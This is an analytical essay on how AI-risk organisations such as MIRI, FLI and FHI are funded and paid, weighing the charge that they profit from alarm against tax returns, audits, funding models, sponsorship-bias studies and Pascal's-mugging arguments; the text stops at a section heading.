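Gifts to MIRI fell to $595,907 in 2024, the lowest figure in the fifteen years of tax returns that ProPublica has extracted. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI took in $5.3 million from all sources, including its investments, and spent $18.7 million. During those years it gave up on its main research programme and turned to warning the public. If the warnings were meant to make money, they raised little at first. But MIRI had savings and wasn't running fundraisers, so the low figures don't show what donors would have given if asked.

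A donor from 2021 might complain instead that MIRI described Buterin's gift as a contribution to its research programme, and within a few years was spending much of its money on publicity. It spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach in 2024, then $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach in 2025. Some of what it now calls research is work on how governments could halt AI. MIRI was open about this change. Hiding it would have been close to fraud, but Soares told supporters five months before the two cryptocurrency gifts arrived that the main research push had failed, and MIRI later announced its new priorities publicly.

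To qualify as a public charity in the usual way, an organisation must get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. Any part of a donor's gifts above 2% of the total generally doesn't count as public support. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives a figure of 66% for 2020–2024, which passes the test but doesn't mean that small donors supply two thirds of MIRI's money. The rules let a charity leave out "unusual grants", and MIRI entered only $5.3 million for 2021 in this calculation, although its return for that year had shown $25.8 million. The difference is about the size of the two cryptocurrency gifts. The 2% cap also doesn't apply to money from another publicly supported charity.

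### The 2025 fundraiser

By late 2025 the savings were running down. MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. It wanted two years' costs in reserve, and its middle estimate for 2026 was $8 million. The sum behind its target was therefore:

2 × $8 million = $16 million needed

$16 million − $10 million held = $6 million to raise

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million, so donors had to supply the other $4.4 million.

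Donors gave $1.8 million. The match brought the total to $3.4 million, which was 57% of the target, but MIRI still called it the best fundraising result in its history. About 350 people gave, more than half of them for the first time. Nearly a third of the donors' money arrived on the last day of the year.

At $8 million a year, $13.4 million would have lasted about 20 months. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. This ended the shortage described in the appeal, which is still online. On the appeal's figures, it brought the reserves to $26.3 million, enough for about three years and three months, or more than two and a half years if spending rose to $10 million a year, the top of MIRI's projections.

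The two rounds of giving also show how much MIRI depends on a few people. It raised $16.3 million in all, of which Moskovitz gave 61% and the 350 donors to the December appeal gave 11%. These figures support the criticism that a handful of rich men keep MIRI going, but the accounts don't show whether those men decide what MIRI believes.

### What MIRI pays

People often claim in online arguments that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would lose their jobs if they stopped predicting doom. The salary figures are about right. In its tax return for 2024, the latest that lists salaries, MIRI reported paying Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614, plus $12,018 and $10,635 in other compensation, which covers deferred pay and untaxed benefits. The researcher Scott Garrabrant received $296,735 plus $222,834 in other compensation, and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive,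 earned $241,531. Fifteen people received more than $100,000. MIRI employed 28 people during the year and spent three quarters of its total outlay on staff.

Yudkowsky's salary at MIRI grew slowly for years and then tripled in 2023, from $188,233 to $573,477, just as he became famous for demanding a halt to AI. In 2024 his salary was slightly larger than the total of all gifts and grants to MIRI, which could afford it from its savings. Anyone who looks only at those two years could reasonably conclude that he had profited from raising alarm about AI.

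Yudkowsky already put humanity's chances of survival near zero in 2022, before the raise, so the raise can't have caused that pessimism. MIRI had also paid someone else as much before. Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work in the language Haskell, joined in 2018 and earned $599,902 in 2021, according to ProPublica, which was 3.6 times Yudkowsky's salary that year. Kmett came to do research, so MIRI was willing to pay around $600,000 for someone it valued before warning the public became its main work.

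Yudkowsky has also said that a supporter once gave him cryptocurrency directly rather than through MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. If so, he depends less on his salary than the tax return suggests, and MIRI's returns don't show everything he has received from people who share his worries.

Defenders of the $600,000 figure compare it with pay in the AI industry. They cite a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000 for a researcher on severe risks at OpenAI, with perhaps another $500,000 in shares, and a range reaching $450,000 for senior researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Soares used to be an engineer at Google and could probably earn more by returning to industry. By these comparisons, his salary is modest, and Yudkowsky's is high for a non-profit but not extraordinary for a well-known person with over twenty years in the field.

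The comparison is somewhat odd because MIRI wants to shut down much of the industry whose salaries make its own look reasonable. A salary of $600,000 is very high compared with what a university pays a philosopher or a malaria charity pays its director. Some people sympathetic to MIRI think the salary was a mistake because it gives critics an easy line of attack, whether or not it is fair pay.

MIRI reported that its board reviewed industry salary data, then discussed and voted on the pay of officers and directors, with anyone who had a conflict of interest staying out. Three of the five voting members were independent, and the outside members took no pay. One of them, Edwin Evans, is also listed as having given MIRI at least $500,000. Evans is unlikely to serve on the board for money, but a board of long-standing supporters may not bargain very hard with the founder over pay.

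None of this looks like insiders looting a nonprofit, which the ban on private inurement is meant to prevent. MIRI disclosed the payments, and people with comparable skills earn similar amounts. But the salary strengthens the milder charge that Yudkowsky has a financial reason not to change his mind, which would have been very hard to support when he was earning $80,000.

### Did the book make money?

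MIRI told donors in 2025 that sales of the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not bring it net income, because the costs of producing and promoting the book "have far exceeded any income".

The audited accounts, published in July 2026, make this believable. MIRI took in $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, up from $6,272 the year before. Its advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309, which would equal 93% of that income if it all went to the book. Total outreach spending rose by about $2 million from 2024, more than five times the book income. The accounts don't separate the book from other outreach, so nobody outside MIRI can work out the exact loss.

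The staff as a group did not earn more from it either. Total salaries fell from $4.3 million in 2024 to $3.9 million in 2025, while payments to outside contractors nearly doubled, to $1.5 million.

The book lost money on sales, but within months of its publication MIRI had its most successful fundraiser and received one of the largest gifts in its history. Some of those donors may have given because of the book. If they did, it brought in many times what it cost.

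### Theft and audits

The one crime in MIRI's records is a theft from the institute. In 2009 it reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803, and it took legal action to recover the money, according to *SIAI*, a review of its early tax returns. This was a serious loss for a small charity, equal to 13% of its income the following year, and it suggests that the institute was careless about who had access to its bank accounts.

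The same review found two mistakes in the filings. One was a discrepancy of less than five dollars, probably a typing error. The other was a 2006 opening balance $70,179 too low, apparently because somebody had left out part of the previous year's costs. The money was not missing, and later returns had the expected figures.

Since then the checks have become stricter. Outside accountants reviewed MIRI's books for 2012 to 2015, and auditors have examined them every year since. The auditors gave the 2024 and 2025 accounts a clean opinion, meaning they found the figures fairly stated in every way that mattered. FLI's auditors did the same for 2025.

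A clean audit opinion is good evidence that the figures weren't invented, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent. Auditors test only a sample of transactions. Both firms also said they were giving no opinion on how well the organisation's internal controls worked, and weak controls probably let the contractor steal from MIRI in 2009. Auditors don't check whether superintelligence will kill everyone either, so a charity could be wrong about that and still have accurate accounts.

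### FHI

FHI's finances are harder to examine because, as part of Oxford, it filed no Form 990. Its researchers held university posts, and outside funders, including Open Philanthropy, paid for part of the work.

Bostrom had no company to sell and no charity board that could raise his pay. The best way to test whether the grants pushed FHI towards studying AI is to compare what it published before and after receiving them.

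### FLI's windfall

FLI's first famous donor was Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Buterin gave far more in 2021.

The second gift began in 2021, when the makers of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge number of their tokens without asking him, hoping that his name would make the coin look respectable. At their peak the tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), he expected the price to collapse, so he sold what he could and began giving money away. MEXC also reports that FLI received a share of the tokens and turned them into about $500 million, though Buterin had thought that only a small part could be sold. That sum is more than seven times MIRI's total income from 2010 to 2024.

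This donation is hard to reconcile with the accusation that FLI sells fear for money. FLI got rich because speculators bid up a joke cryptocurrency for a few weeks and Buterin wanted to be rid of his holdings, not because it ran frightening adverts. He has since distanced himself from some of what FLI does, especially its turn to large-scale political action, but his objections have not stopped it. That counts against the idea that rich donors control what these organisations say.

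According to its *Financial Statements*, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, about six times as much as MIRI. Of this, it gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, $5.0 million on payroll, and $4.4 million on legal and professional fees.

More than 99% of FLI's income in 2025, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit. FLI's executive director sits on both boards and those of six other non-profits, including the Future of Life Foundation and Future of Life Europe. FLI did no fundraising that year. Its net assets at year-end were $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks of spending, so it depends on continued funding from Lightcone. The money probably came originally from Buterin's tokens, but FLI's 2025 accounts show no source before Lightcone.

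Groups of linked charities are common and can exist for good legal reasons, but they make the money harder to follow. FLI and its linked charities pay some of each other's costs, so at the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 while FLI owed the foundation $430,343. Readers can't tell from FLI's accounts alone how much the whole group holds and spends.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute paid one board member $470,826 through the payroll and also paid a board member $333,185 in consulting fees. Its audited accounts name nobody and describe the work in both cases only as "various services". A founder who runs a charity with a budget of $46 million might well earn the first sum, but an outsider can't judge from "various services" whether the consulting fee was reasonable. MIRI's tax return is more informative about pay, because it lists each highly paid person's name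 and job title.

The charge of frightening the public into giving fits FLI poorly, because the public supplied less than 1% of its income in 2025 and FLI wasn't asking for more. A better complaint is that FLI answers to very few people. An organisation with one funder, whose board overlaps with its own, doesn't have to persuade anyone new each year that its work is worth funding.

### The $2.879 billion total

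Nirit Weiss-Blatt has tried to add up the money behind the whole field. Her total rose from half a billion dollars at the end of 2023 to more than $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.879 billion in October 2026. She traced much of the money to a few donors, whom Fortune (2025) listed as Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of the latest total, or roughly $2.04 billion. The FLI network accounts for $486.2 million, or 17%, and everyone else for about $350 million, or 12%. The FLI figure is close to what Buterin's tokens are said to have fetched, so much of it probably came from that one windfall in 2021.

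The total also includes internal transfers and projections, either of which can make it too large. A projection is money that somebody expects to give or spend but may never materialize. Projections can also be too low. MIRI's fundraiser had raised only 57% of its target when the appeal ended, but MIRI then received twice the full target from two people.

Transfers between related organisations can also lead to double counting. According to FLI's accounts for 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million, and FLI gave $26.7 million to other charities. Adding the two would give $71.9 million, although only $45.2 million had come in from Lightcone. Each further transfer between related organisations would add the same dollars again. A sound total would count money once, either when it leaves the original donor or when somebody finally spends it on salaries, adverts or research.

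The rise from $1 billion to nearly $3 billion in less than a year may therefore be partly due to what Weiss-Blatt counted, as well as to new giving. Her main point still holds, because even if half of the $2.879 billion were projections and double counting, more than $1.4 billion would remain, and most of the counted money comes from a single foundation that one couple largely funds.

The total doesn't show how rich any particular institute is. MIRI's entire income from 2010 to 2024, including cryptocurrency gifts and investment returns, was about $65 million, or 2.3% of Weiss-Blatt's figure. A reader who sees "$2.879 billion" next to Yudkowsky's photograph will greatly overestimate how much he has had to spend.

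## How does living on donations differ from earning revenue?

MIRI and FLI live almost entirely on donations, and their donors cannot easily tell what their money achieved. Someone who gives MIRI $1,000 to make extinction less likely gets the same benefit as people who gave nothing, and cannot know whether the risk went down. A bakery's customers, by contrast, can tell the same day whether the bread is good. The serious part of the complaint about a fear industry is that this arrangement rewards raising alarm, without customers who can recognize and reject a false one. But other ways of funding research have their own faults, and none rewards researchers simply for being right.

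### Five ways to pay for research

| Source of money | Who pays | Who should benefit | Who judges the work | What ends the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customers | The same customers | Customers, by using it | They stop buying |
| Contract work | A client, often a government department | The client, and perhaps the public | The client's staff | The client runs out of questions, money or patience |
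| Government grants with peer review | Taxpayers | Science and the public | Other researchers in the field | Reviewers prefer other proposals, or the budget shrinks |
| University budgets | Students, taxpayers and past benefactors | Students and scholarship | Colleagues who appoint and promote | The university closes the post or the unit |
| Gifts | Donors | Mostly other people, some not yet born | Donors and their advisers | Donors lose interest, money or faith |

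The RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, gets most of its money from contracts. *RAND Corporation*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, puts its fiscal 2022 revenue at $356.2 million, most of it from the federal government. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers drive most of its research questions, and that it does not advocate particular policies. Such an institute has little reason to frighten the public, but it does need to stay on good terms with the department that will commission next year's study. It also can't support itself by studying questions that no client has thought to ask. RAND seeks gifts to study such questions, which it says may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

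Government money also brings extra checks. The auditors of RAND's latest accounts (2026) tested whether it had complied with certain terms of its contracts and grant agreements, as government auditing standards require. Private donors can attach similar conditions to their gifts, but they don't have to.

Resources for the Future (RFF), a Washington think tank that studies environmental economics, is closer to MIRI. According to RFF's *Financial Reporting*, grants and contributions supplied over 74% of its $18.8 million operating revenue in fiscal 2025. It also draws on income from its building and on a $56.2 million reserve fund, which would cover its 2026 budget for almost three and a half years. That is slightly longer than MIRI's reserves would last after Moskovitz's gift. Relative to spending, MIRI's savings are therefore no larger than those of a respectable think tank that doesn't warn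 of an apocalypse, though several years of savings may look odd in an organization that thinks time is short.

Many institutes draw income from several sources. Whitehead Institute's *Financial Summary* (2025) shows that the Massachusetts biomedical research institute had income of $128.4 million. Intellectual property brought in $53.1 million, investments $28.3 million, companies and foundations $21.7 million, federal grants $13.3 million, and gifts and other revenue $12.0 million. Whitehead could survive the loss of any one of these sources, though losing its intellectual property income would hurt. MIRI can't easily spread its risk this way, because nobody will pay to license its warnings that everyone may die.

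MIRI would probably have struggled to get ordinary research grants in its early years. Peer review keeps out a fair amount of nonsense, but it works badly for a subject with hardly any established researchers. In 2005, an agency seeking expert reviews of a proposal on aligning superintelligence would have had to ask either computer scientists who mostly thought the subject was science fiction or people who already knew Yudkowsky. A donation needs only one person's approval, so rich individuals can fund work that every committee would reject. Both crank projects and some new fields get started this way.

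### Why donors trust charities

In 1980, the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann published the best-known explanation of why non-profits exist. Buyers usually keep a firm honest by comparing what they got with what it promised. They can't do this if they never see the product, a situation Hansmann called contract failure. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed a family abroad, for example, will probably never meet the family. If the agency were an ordinary company, its owners could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money.

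The US tax-law ban on private inurement is one form of a more general rule, the non-distribution constraint, which bars a non-profit from distributing its surplus to owners or insiders. Because managers can't pocket what they save by cheating, they have less reason to cheat, and donors have some reason to trust them without inspecting their work.

AI safety is an extreme case of contract failure. A donor who funds grain shipments could, with enough trouble, fly out and count the sacks, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. If MIRI is right about what failure would look like, donors couldn't respond to it either, because it would kill them.

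Legal scholars have disputed Hansmann's theory ever since, though some of their objections hardly apply to MIRI. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure describes the problem of donors, who pay for something on behalf of others, and confuses matters when applied to customers. MIRI's supporters are donors, so Ellman's narrower theory still covers them. In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund point out that buyers are much better informed than they used to be. Students can now learn a great deal from university rankings, while dental practices, whose work patients can hardly judge, are mostly run for profit. This is a fair objection to Hansmann's theory as a general account of non-profits, but donors have no ranking that shows how much extinction risk each institute has removed.

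*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises a more damaging objection, concluding that non-profit status is no signal of quality. Managers want income or leisure, and poor work takes less money and effort than good work, so a non-profit's managers can gain from doing poor work even if they never receive a dividend. An untrustworthy person can also set up a charity as easily as a trustworthy one.

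That is a little too strong for donors, since the constraint does rule out the simplest way of robbing them, but it leaves other rewards open. It allows large salaries if they are reasonable for the job. According to InfluenceWatch, RAND's president received $744,020 in base pay and $352,754 in bonuses and incentives in 2021, together nearly twice what MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2024. The constraint also doesn't limit fame or the pleasure of having predicted the danger early. Nor does it stop a director from wanting a bigger staff and budget, which a sincere director will want more than a cynical one. For a campaigning institute, these rewards probably matter more than money, and they grow with public attention. A donor who knows only that MIRI is a charity therefore knows something about where the money can't go, but almost nothing about whether the work is any good.

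### How an obscure cause wins money

MIRI's subject was obscure for years, which sounds like a handicap for anyone raising money. Among effective altruists it could be an advantage. Their funders commonly compare causes by three measures: importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that the career advice charity 80,000 Hours popularised, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

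good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose between a famous disease and an obscure hazard. The figures below are invented.

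| | Famous disease | Obscure hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 0.1% | 20% |
| Good done by the $1 million | 100 units | 1,000 units |

The hazard is a tenth as important as the disease and half as tractable, but the donor does ten times as much good by working on it. Almost nobody else works on the hazard, so $1 million greatly increases the total effort.

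Neglectedness is a sound reason to fund a cause. The first few researchers on a problem can take the easy and valuable questions, while the ten-thousandth has to look harder for useful work. A donor who ignored neglectedness would keep adding money to causes that are already popular. So an institute can honestly tell donors that they should support it because hardly anyone else does.

The same formula can reward a misleading description. If spending on the hazard rises to $50 million, an extra $1 million adds only 2%, and the good it does falls to 100 units, level with the disease. A fundraiser who wants the old score back can define the problem more narrowly, so that only $5 million of the spending counts. That is fair if the importance figure shrinks too, because solving a smaller problem does less good. If the fundraiser counts only the $5 million but keeps the full value of solving the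 original problem, the score rises tenfold even though the extra $1 million does no more good than before.

People disagree about whether making present AI systems reliable counts as work on preventing extinction, so an institute can make its own area look neglected by defining it narrowly. As more money enters the field, each institute has more reason to do this. A donor can guard against it by asking how much work in that area would be worth if everyone working outside it failed.

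Some subjects, such as perpetual motion, are also neglected because sensible people have looked into them and found nothing. The tractability estimate should rule these out, but in a new field the people best placed to make that estimate are often the ones applying for the grant. If the importance estimate includes everyone who might ever live, it can become so large that errors in the tractability and neglectedness estimates hardly seem to matter.

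### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor made the best-known argument from inside the community that money distorts beliefs about AI. Taylor's 2019 LessWrong post "The AI Timelines Scam" argues that people in AI gain by predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive soon. A project that might transform the world in ten years attracts more money than one that might do so in a hundred.

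Taylor's main examples came from outside AI safety. Henry Markram, founder of the Human Brain Project, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, spent about $400 million trying to build AI through parallel logic programming and also failed, but fear of falling behind Japan helped other countries justify their own spending. In conversations about AI risk, Taylor heard a similar argument that others would soon build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first and keep the strategy private. The secrecy made such claims hard for outsiders to check, and researchers who criticised the field, from Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s to Gary Marcus, met hostility.

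Taylor described the evidence as highly suggestive rather than conclusive, and did not say that the people involved were knowingly lying. When the blogger Scott Alexander objected to using "scam" for "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning", Taylor replied that a pyramid scheme works in much the same way whether or not its organiser is conscious of lying. The damage to investors is much the same either way, but fraud depends on what the organiser knew, and a post with "scam" in its title was likely to make readers think Taylor was alleging deliberate deception.

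Alexander also objected that one could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards *long* timelines. Other commenters gave reasons for such a bias. They said that AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises led to disappointment and funding collapsed, that many feared another, and that forecasting AGI in the distant future made them look sober. One commenter listed Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks as eminent people who had all said publicly that AGI was far away. Taylor had cited Zachary Lipton's criticism of Marcus as an example of the hostility. Lipton agreed with much of the post but said that the quotation lacked its context, and Taylor apologised and added a note.

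One of the replies is more relevant to MIRI and FHI than the post itself. The commenter observed that think tanks and universities sell advice, so they have even more reason than businesses to say that a new technology is extremely dangerous. Saying that AI brings great opportunities and great risks, and that people need guidance, helps promote an institute that offers it. The commenter added that the message might still be true.

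A MIRI employee, speaking personally, thought that Taylor had conflated several things. Technology executives were plausibly too optimistic, the employee said, but this did not show that researchers should discuss dangerous ideas in the open. The employee also suggested that people might *act* as if AGI were near without thinking it likely. Another commenter explained how, citing an argument by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra month of work is worth more than if AI comes late. This is the neglectedness argument again, applied to possible futures instead of causes. It can justify spending more on early scenarios, but a reply pointed out that one should settle how probable the scenarios are before deciding how to weight them.

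Taylor admitted that the post would have been very different, or would not have existed, if the technical case for AGI arriving soon had seemed any good. So the post's argument about incentives rested on a technical judgement that it did not defend. In the comments, Taylor put a 99% probability on human-level AI needing a number of lifetimes of training more than 10,000 times the number of Go games AlphaZero had needed. A critic put the probability nearer 50% and found little basis for Taylor's figure except guesswork.

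Taylor's post has aged badly as a guide to AI. It cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years as a sign of how far the distortion had spread. Five years later, a reader remarked that the people Taylor thought deluded now looked very accurate. Another participant returned after six years to say that the AI boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. The executives had a financial reason to expect rapid progress, but progress was in fact rapid. The post was about when advanced AI would arrive, though, so its failure doesn't show that institutes whose income depends on warnings judge the danger correctly.

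### What drug trials show about sponsors

Better evidence that funding influences research findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 60 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

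The industry's studies were no weaker on most of the checks that reviewers apply, and slightly better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the real treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and colleagues listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report, and the "spin" they put on the conclusion.

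More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry money and 80.1% of trials with mixed funding. Both groups had industry money, so the comparison doesn't cover fully independent trials. Companies may also back the drugs most likely to work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

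*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, reported larger effects when industry had not paid for them. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. That gap could be chance, but it fits the idea that money can affect what researchers write about a result more than the result itself. The paper also shows that researchers with no sponsor to please can still report large effects, perhaps because striking findings help careers.

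Researchers can measure sponsorship bias in medicine because most trials declare who paid and many are uniform enough to pool, as Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. There are no hundreds of comparable studies, paid for by funders with different interests, on whether superintelligence will kill everyone, so one can't use the 1.27 figure to discount estimates from MIRI, FHI or FLI. The incentives also differ, because a drug company profits directly when a trial goes well, whereas a donor who fears extinction doesn't profit financially from learning that the fear was justified.

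The lesson about where bias can enter does carry over. If careful, well-blinded trials can still favour their sponsor, then rigorous methods don't guarantee that a paper's author chose the question fairly or that the conclusion fits the evidence. An AI safety researcher might prove a sound theorem about an idealised agent and then claim more about real systems than the theorem supports. A reader would be more likely to find that mistake in the introduction or the press release than in the proof.

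### A few donors with one outlook

A charity that depends on a single foundation has to keep the foundation's programme officer persuaded, while one with 100,000 small donors can annoy a few thousand of them. AI safety organisations face this pressure whatever the foundation intends. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It kept operating by spending its savings. Redwood's tax return doesn't show which donors stopped or why, and a large multi-year grant can produce the same pattern. But an institute whose income can fall by 99.8% in a year will think hard about what its main funder wants.

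The article estimates that Coefficient Giving provides 30% to 40% of all tracked money for AI safety research. This estimate is rougher than it looks, because the article uses the same $336 million for grants to AI safety since 2017 and for grants to all causes since 2011. Weiss-Blatt's count gave the foundation 71% of a broader total. Either share is large, and Coefficient Giving itself has said that the field needs more funders. It has also begun recruiting founders to start organisations where it sees gaps, so it increasingly decides which questions anyone works on. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety project, described the market as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had a grievance, because Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, but his description isn't obviously wrong.

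Several donors can still narrow a field if they share a culture and would refuse the same proposals. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the AI safety community's thinking to transhumanism, the rationalists and effective altruism, and report the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture". They also note that some of the dangers may only appear in the future, so no one gets feedback on whether a strategy works. Without that feedback, shared assumptions can last a long time.

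Donors don't necessarily reward the most extreme alarm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought AGI much further off than he did, and disaster less likely. He cited a 2020 estimate by its researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the median date 30 years away. These beliefs, he wrote, "were in control of funding", at the expense of saner ones. If he is right, MIRI could most easily have pleased the field's largest funder by sounding less worried, but it didn't do so.

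Yudkowsky was not neutral, and he asked readers to correct him. One respondent, describing their own past views, said that the top of their range for the chance of ruin would now be lower than before, perhaps around 50%. One person's change of mind proves little, but it is not what one would expect if working in the field steadily made everyone more pessimistic. If a single foundation's view of timelines decided what got funded, as Yudkowsky complained, then the critics are right that concentrated funding shaped the field, though in a more moderate direction than the phrase "fear industry" suggests.

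Funders don't always get flattering results, either. Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has marked it down three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. METR, which tests AI models, sought donors outside the usual circle to avoid depending on any one donor. It still needs AI companies to let it test their unreleased models, and they could stop if they disliked its findings.

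FHI had to satisfy its faculty as well as its donors, since it could neither hire anyone nor raise money without the faculty's consent. In principle that protects scholarship, because a rich enthusiast can't pay to expand the institute if the professors object. But a faculty may object for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute blames "administrative headwinds" and doesn't mention a dispute over whether its ideas were sound. MIRI doesn't need a faculty's consent, and could still pay its staff for three years if it lost the respect of every philosopher at Oxford.

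## Does the appeal for money rest on tiny chances of vast losses?

Critics accuse people who warn about AI of winning donations by sophistry. They say a fundraiser makes up a small probability that a donation will prevent extinction and multiplies it by an astronomical number of future lives, which makes the donation look like a bargain. If a donor objects that the probability is too high, the fundraiser can divide it by a million and the donation still does, because the number of lives is so large. The same reasoning would justify paying anyone who claimed to be protecting the future.

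In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) linked this reasoning to money. He wrote that it is easy to make the sums come out right, "especially if you invent ...". He thought the argument flattered people who saw themselves as saviours of mankind, and gave some of them "a lucrative income stream". "Lucrative" was an exaggeration for MIRI, whose income and salaries were modest at the time, but Evans was right that rich benefactors were beginning to listen, as Musk's gift to FLI that year shows. He also noted that some of the argument's loudest proponents had been the first to identify what was wrong with it.

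### The mugger

In his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but anyone who judges actions by expected value, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, seems to have to pay, because the number of victims is so large that even a tiny chance of their deaths outweighs five dollars.

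Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that did such sums literally and lacked the human instinct to laugh at the result. He admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal:

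1,000 quadrillion days × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) = 100 expected days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The founders of MIRI and FHI had both published this objection years before Evans used it against their field. They are therefore less likely to have been using the trick knowingly, but people can still commit a fallacy they have described.

### Bostrom's future lives

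The figures that critics have in mind come from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, the sum is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Cutting the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred million. Bostrom went on to consider minds that run on computers across the reachable universe, which raised the total to 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. His own inputs give a different answer:

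0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion, but correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion. It is hard to see what a calculation measures if an error that large doesn't affect the conclusion.

The tiny number in Bostrom's argument is the reduction in risk that somebody might achieve, not the risk itself. He called estimates of 10–20% for all existential risks this century fairly typical among people who had studied them, but warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. He also described his rule of putting existential risk first as a rule of thumb at best, and conceded in a note that his kind of ethics had unresolved problems with "extremely small chances". He was writing for a policy journal, but any institute that claims to reduce the risk can use his figures to raise money.

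The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised such sums for how they treat population and risk over time. To produce 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries, not just this one. If it instead faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would last about five centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, as Bostrom assumes, that comes to about five billion expected lives. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one century on average, or a billion lives, which is ten million times fewer than 10¹⁶. Thorstad also objects to assuming that people will fill all the available room, since they may choose to have fewer children.

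The usual reply is that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, which would restore the huge numbers. That might be true, but the case for donating then depends on a forecast about the very distant future that Bostrom takes for granted in his calculation.

### Eight lives per dollar

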